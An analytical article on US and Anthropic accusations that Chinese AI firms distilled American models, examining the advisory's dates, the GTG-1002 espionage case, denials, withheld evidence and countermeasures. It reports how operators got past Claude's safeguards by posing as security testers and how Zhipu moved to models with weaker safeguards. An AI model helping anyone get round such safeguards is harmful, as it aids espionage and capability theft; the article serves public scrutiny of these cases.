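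### The dates in the government advisory

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's September report, which omits the sixth, StepFun, but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the original V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so most of them could not have been used to train those releases.

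| American model on the list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

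Grok 4 was released only days after the end of June, so "mid-2025" might include it. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are much harder to fit into that period. The original R1 couldn't have learned from any of the models in the last five rows unless DeepSeek had access long before their release, which the advisory doesn't allege.

The most likely explanation is careless labelling. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and the first V3.2 version at the end of September. The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" for all these versions and given the wrong end date. The May version of R1, for instance, could have used Claude 3.7 but still not GPT-5.

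The dates therefore disprove the accusation as the advisory words it, but they don't clear DeepSeek. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before the original V3 and R1, and DeepSeek could have collected answers from newer models for later versions. The agencies would have to match each American model with a particular DeepSeek version before anyone could check the claim.

The section on MiniMax contains the same kind of error, listing Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for MiniMax's M2 model, which came out in October. Later versions of M2 might explain this too. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights, so collecting its answers hardly counts as extracting a restricted capability.

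The advisory also claims that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only in the last stages of training. Anthropic's September report mentions only one case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt by Zhipu to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, which Zhipu gave up after the safeguards hindered it. The agencies may have had other information about Moonshot, since Anthropic reported only selected cases.

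The US government accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model for K3 and using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), and repeating the accusation in September did not strengthen the evidence for it.

The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is fairer. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had warned in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It was therefore a poor estimate of the model's development cost, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

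### Espionage as a test of the same methods

Anthropic had used similar methods in November 2025 to accuse a group it calls GTG-1002 of espionage. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has seen misusing AI.) Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating its extent and banning accounts as it found them. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

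The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Individual requests could therefore look harmless, as they do in a distillation campaign, so Anthropic had to connect them to see the attack. The company concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but didn't name an agency or any individuals.

Security researchers criticised the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders couldn't easily connect the campaign with known hackers. Anthropic may have had good evidence that one operator was behind the accounts, but readers couldn't verify the link to the Chinese state.

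Espionage should be easier to confirm than distillation because it leaves traces on the victims' computers. In its September report, Anthropic made better use of such evidence in the case of GTG-20006, a group that attacked Ukrainian and European government targets. It published technical indicators, the malware's names and an alias used by a Russian-speaking operator, and compared its findings with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel wifi, in July. Other investigators can check much of this without seeing Anthropic's account records.

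Propaganda can leave public evidence of who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that the company banned and linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Investigators can compare text from such accounts with what a network publishes. They usually can't make a similar comparison for distillation, because a distiller's training data normally stays private.

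AI is also making sophistication a less useful clue to who is behind an operation. Investigators used to suspect a government when an operation needed many skilled people and custom tools. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of government involvement, because the methods it documented in November 2025 have spread to criminals and individuals. Investigators will have to rely more on an operator's targets, infrastructure and mistakes.

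### Denials and withheld evidence

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. This may be true, but a model with a new architecture can also be trained on distilled data. Moonshot issued the denial before Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had relayed its customers' requests, so the denial doesn't address that claim.

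The Chinese government rejected the advisory on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Foreign Ministry, called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of stigmatising China, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Distillation is ordinary, as the Ministry of Commerce says, but that doesn't entitle a company to use stolen payment cards or pass its customers' confidential files to a competitor, which is what Anthropic alleges.

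The American companies have a stake in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It can also be accused of hypocrisy, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its account records are accurate.

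The lack of published evidence is a stronger objection. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for its accusation against people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI replied that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Withholding some of it is reasonable, since details of how a provider connected the accounts would help the operators avoid detection next time. The records may also contain private material from customers who did not know their requests were going to another company.

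Neither reason prevents an independent examiner from seeing the evidence in confidence. OpenAI shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's members include some of the accusers. A court or an outside auditor with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

Later accusations have even less public support. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays The Information's reporting that both companies relied heavily on Astra's answers to train their latest models. The claims came largely from unnamed sources, and nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support them.

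Reporters have found some evidence outside the providers' records. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These describe researchers using American models to produce training material and companies building software to automate the process. The documents make it hard to dispute that distillation is a general practice in China, but they can't confirm who controlled a particular cluster of accounts.

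A source familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. If so, Zhipu had been relying on answers from other companies' models. The source is anonymous, and new limits on computing power may delay the model further, but this evidence about Zhipu's training doesn't come from an American competitor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates first, because distilled data is most useful in the later stages of training.

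### Bans, shared findings and threatened sanctions

The evidence required to act against a suspected culprit should depend on the consequences of the action. A provider can suspend an account on fairly limited evidence if it lets the customer appeal. Publicly naming a company can harm innocent employees and investors, and sanctions can cut the company off from suppliers, so these steps require better evidence of who ran the accounts and what they did with the model's answers.

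Bans have been the most common response. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation, but Just Security notes that new accounts appeared within hours of earlier bans. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. It can also require suspected resellers to verify their identity.

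Banning an account can't undo what its operator has already built. unwire.hk describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

According to Help Net Security, the agencies also recommend that providers send suspected distillers to a weaker model or give them less detailed reasoning, without telling them. This avoids alerting the operator, but a wrongly suspected customer would pay for worse answers and not know to appeal. The risk is greater when a thief uses an honest company's API key, because the company's own staff might receive the degraded answers too. The company would at least learn from a visible suspension that something was wrong.

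Companies also share their findings, as the agencies recommend. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop accounts that reached its models through their services, and used government channels to share what it had learned.

Government penalties have been slower. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as Khaleej Times points out, although collecting answers through fraudulent accounts can break contracts and possibly other laws. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation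 that amounted to such theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

The November limits on rented computing power affect several of the accused companies, but they apply based on where a company is headquartered, so the government didn't have to prove that any of them had distilled an American model.

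Even effective action by one provider may only shift the misuse to other models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu's staff, after failing with Fable, switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The unnamed sources in The Information's report said the same had happened with Astra, after Anthropic's new restrictions drove DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI.
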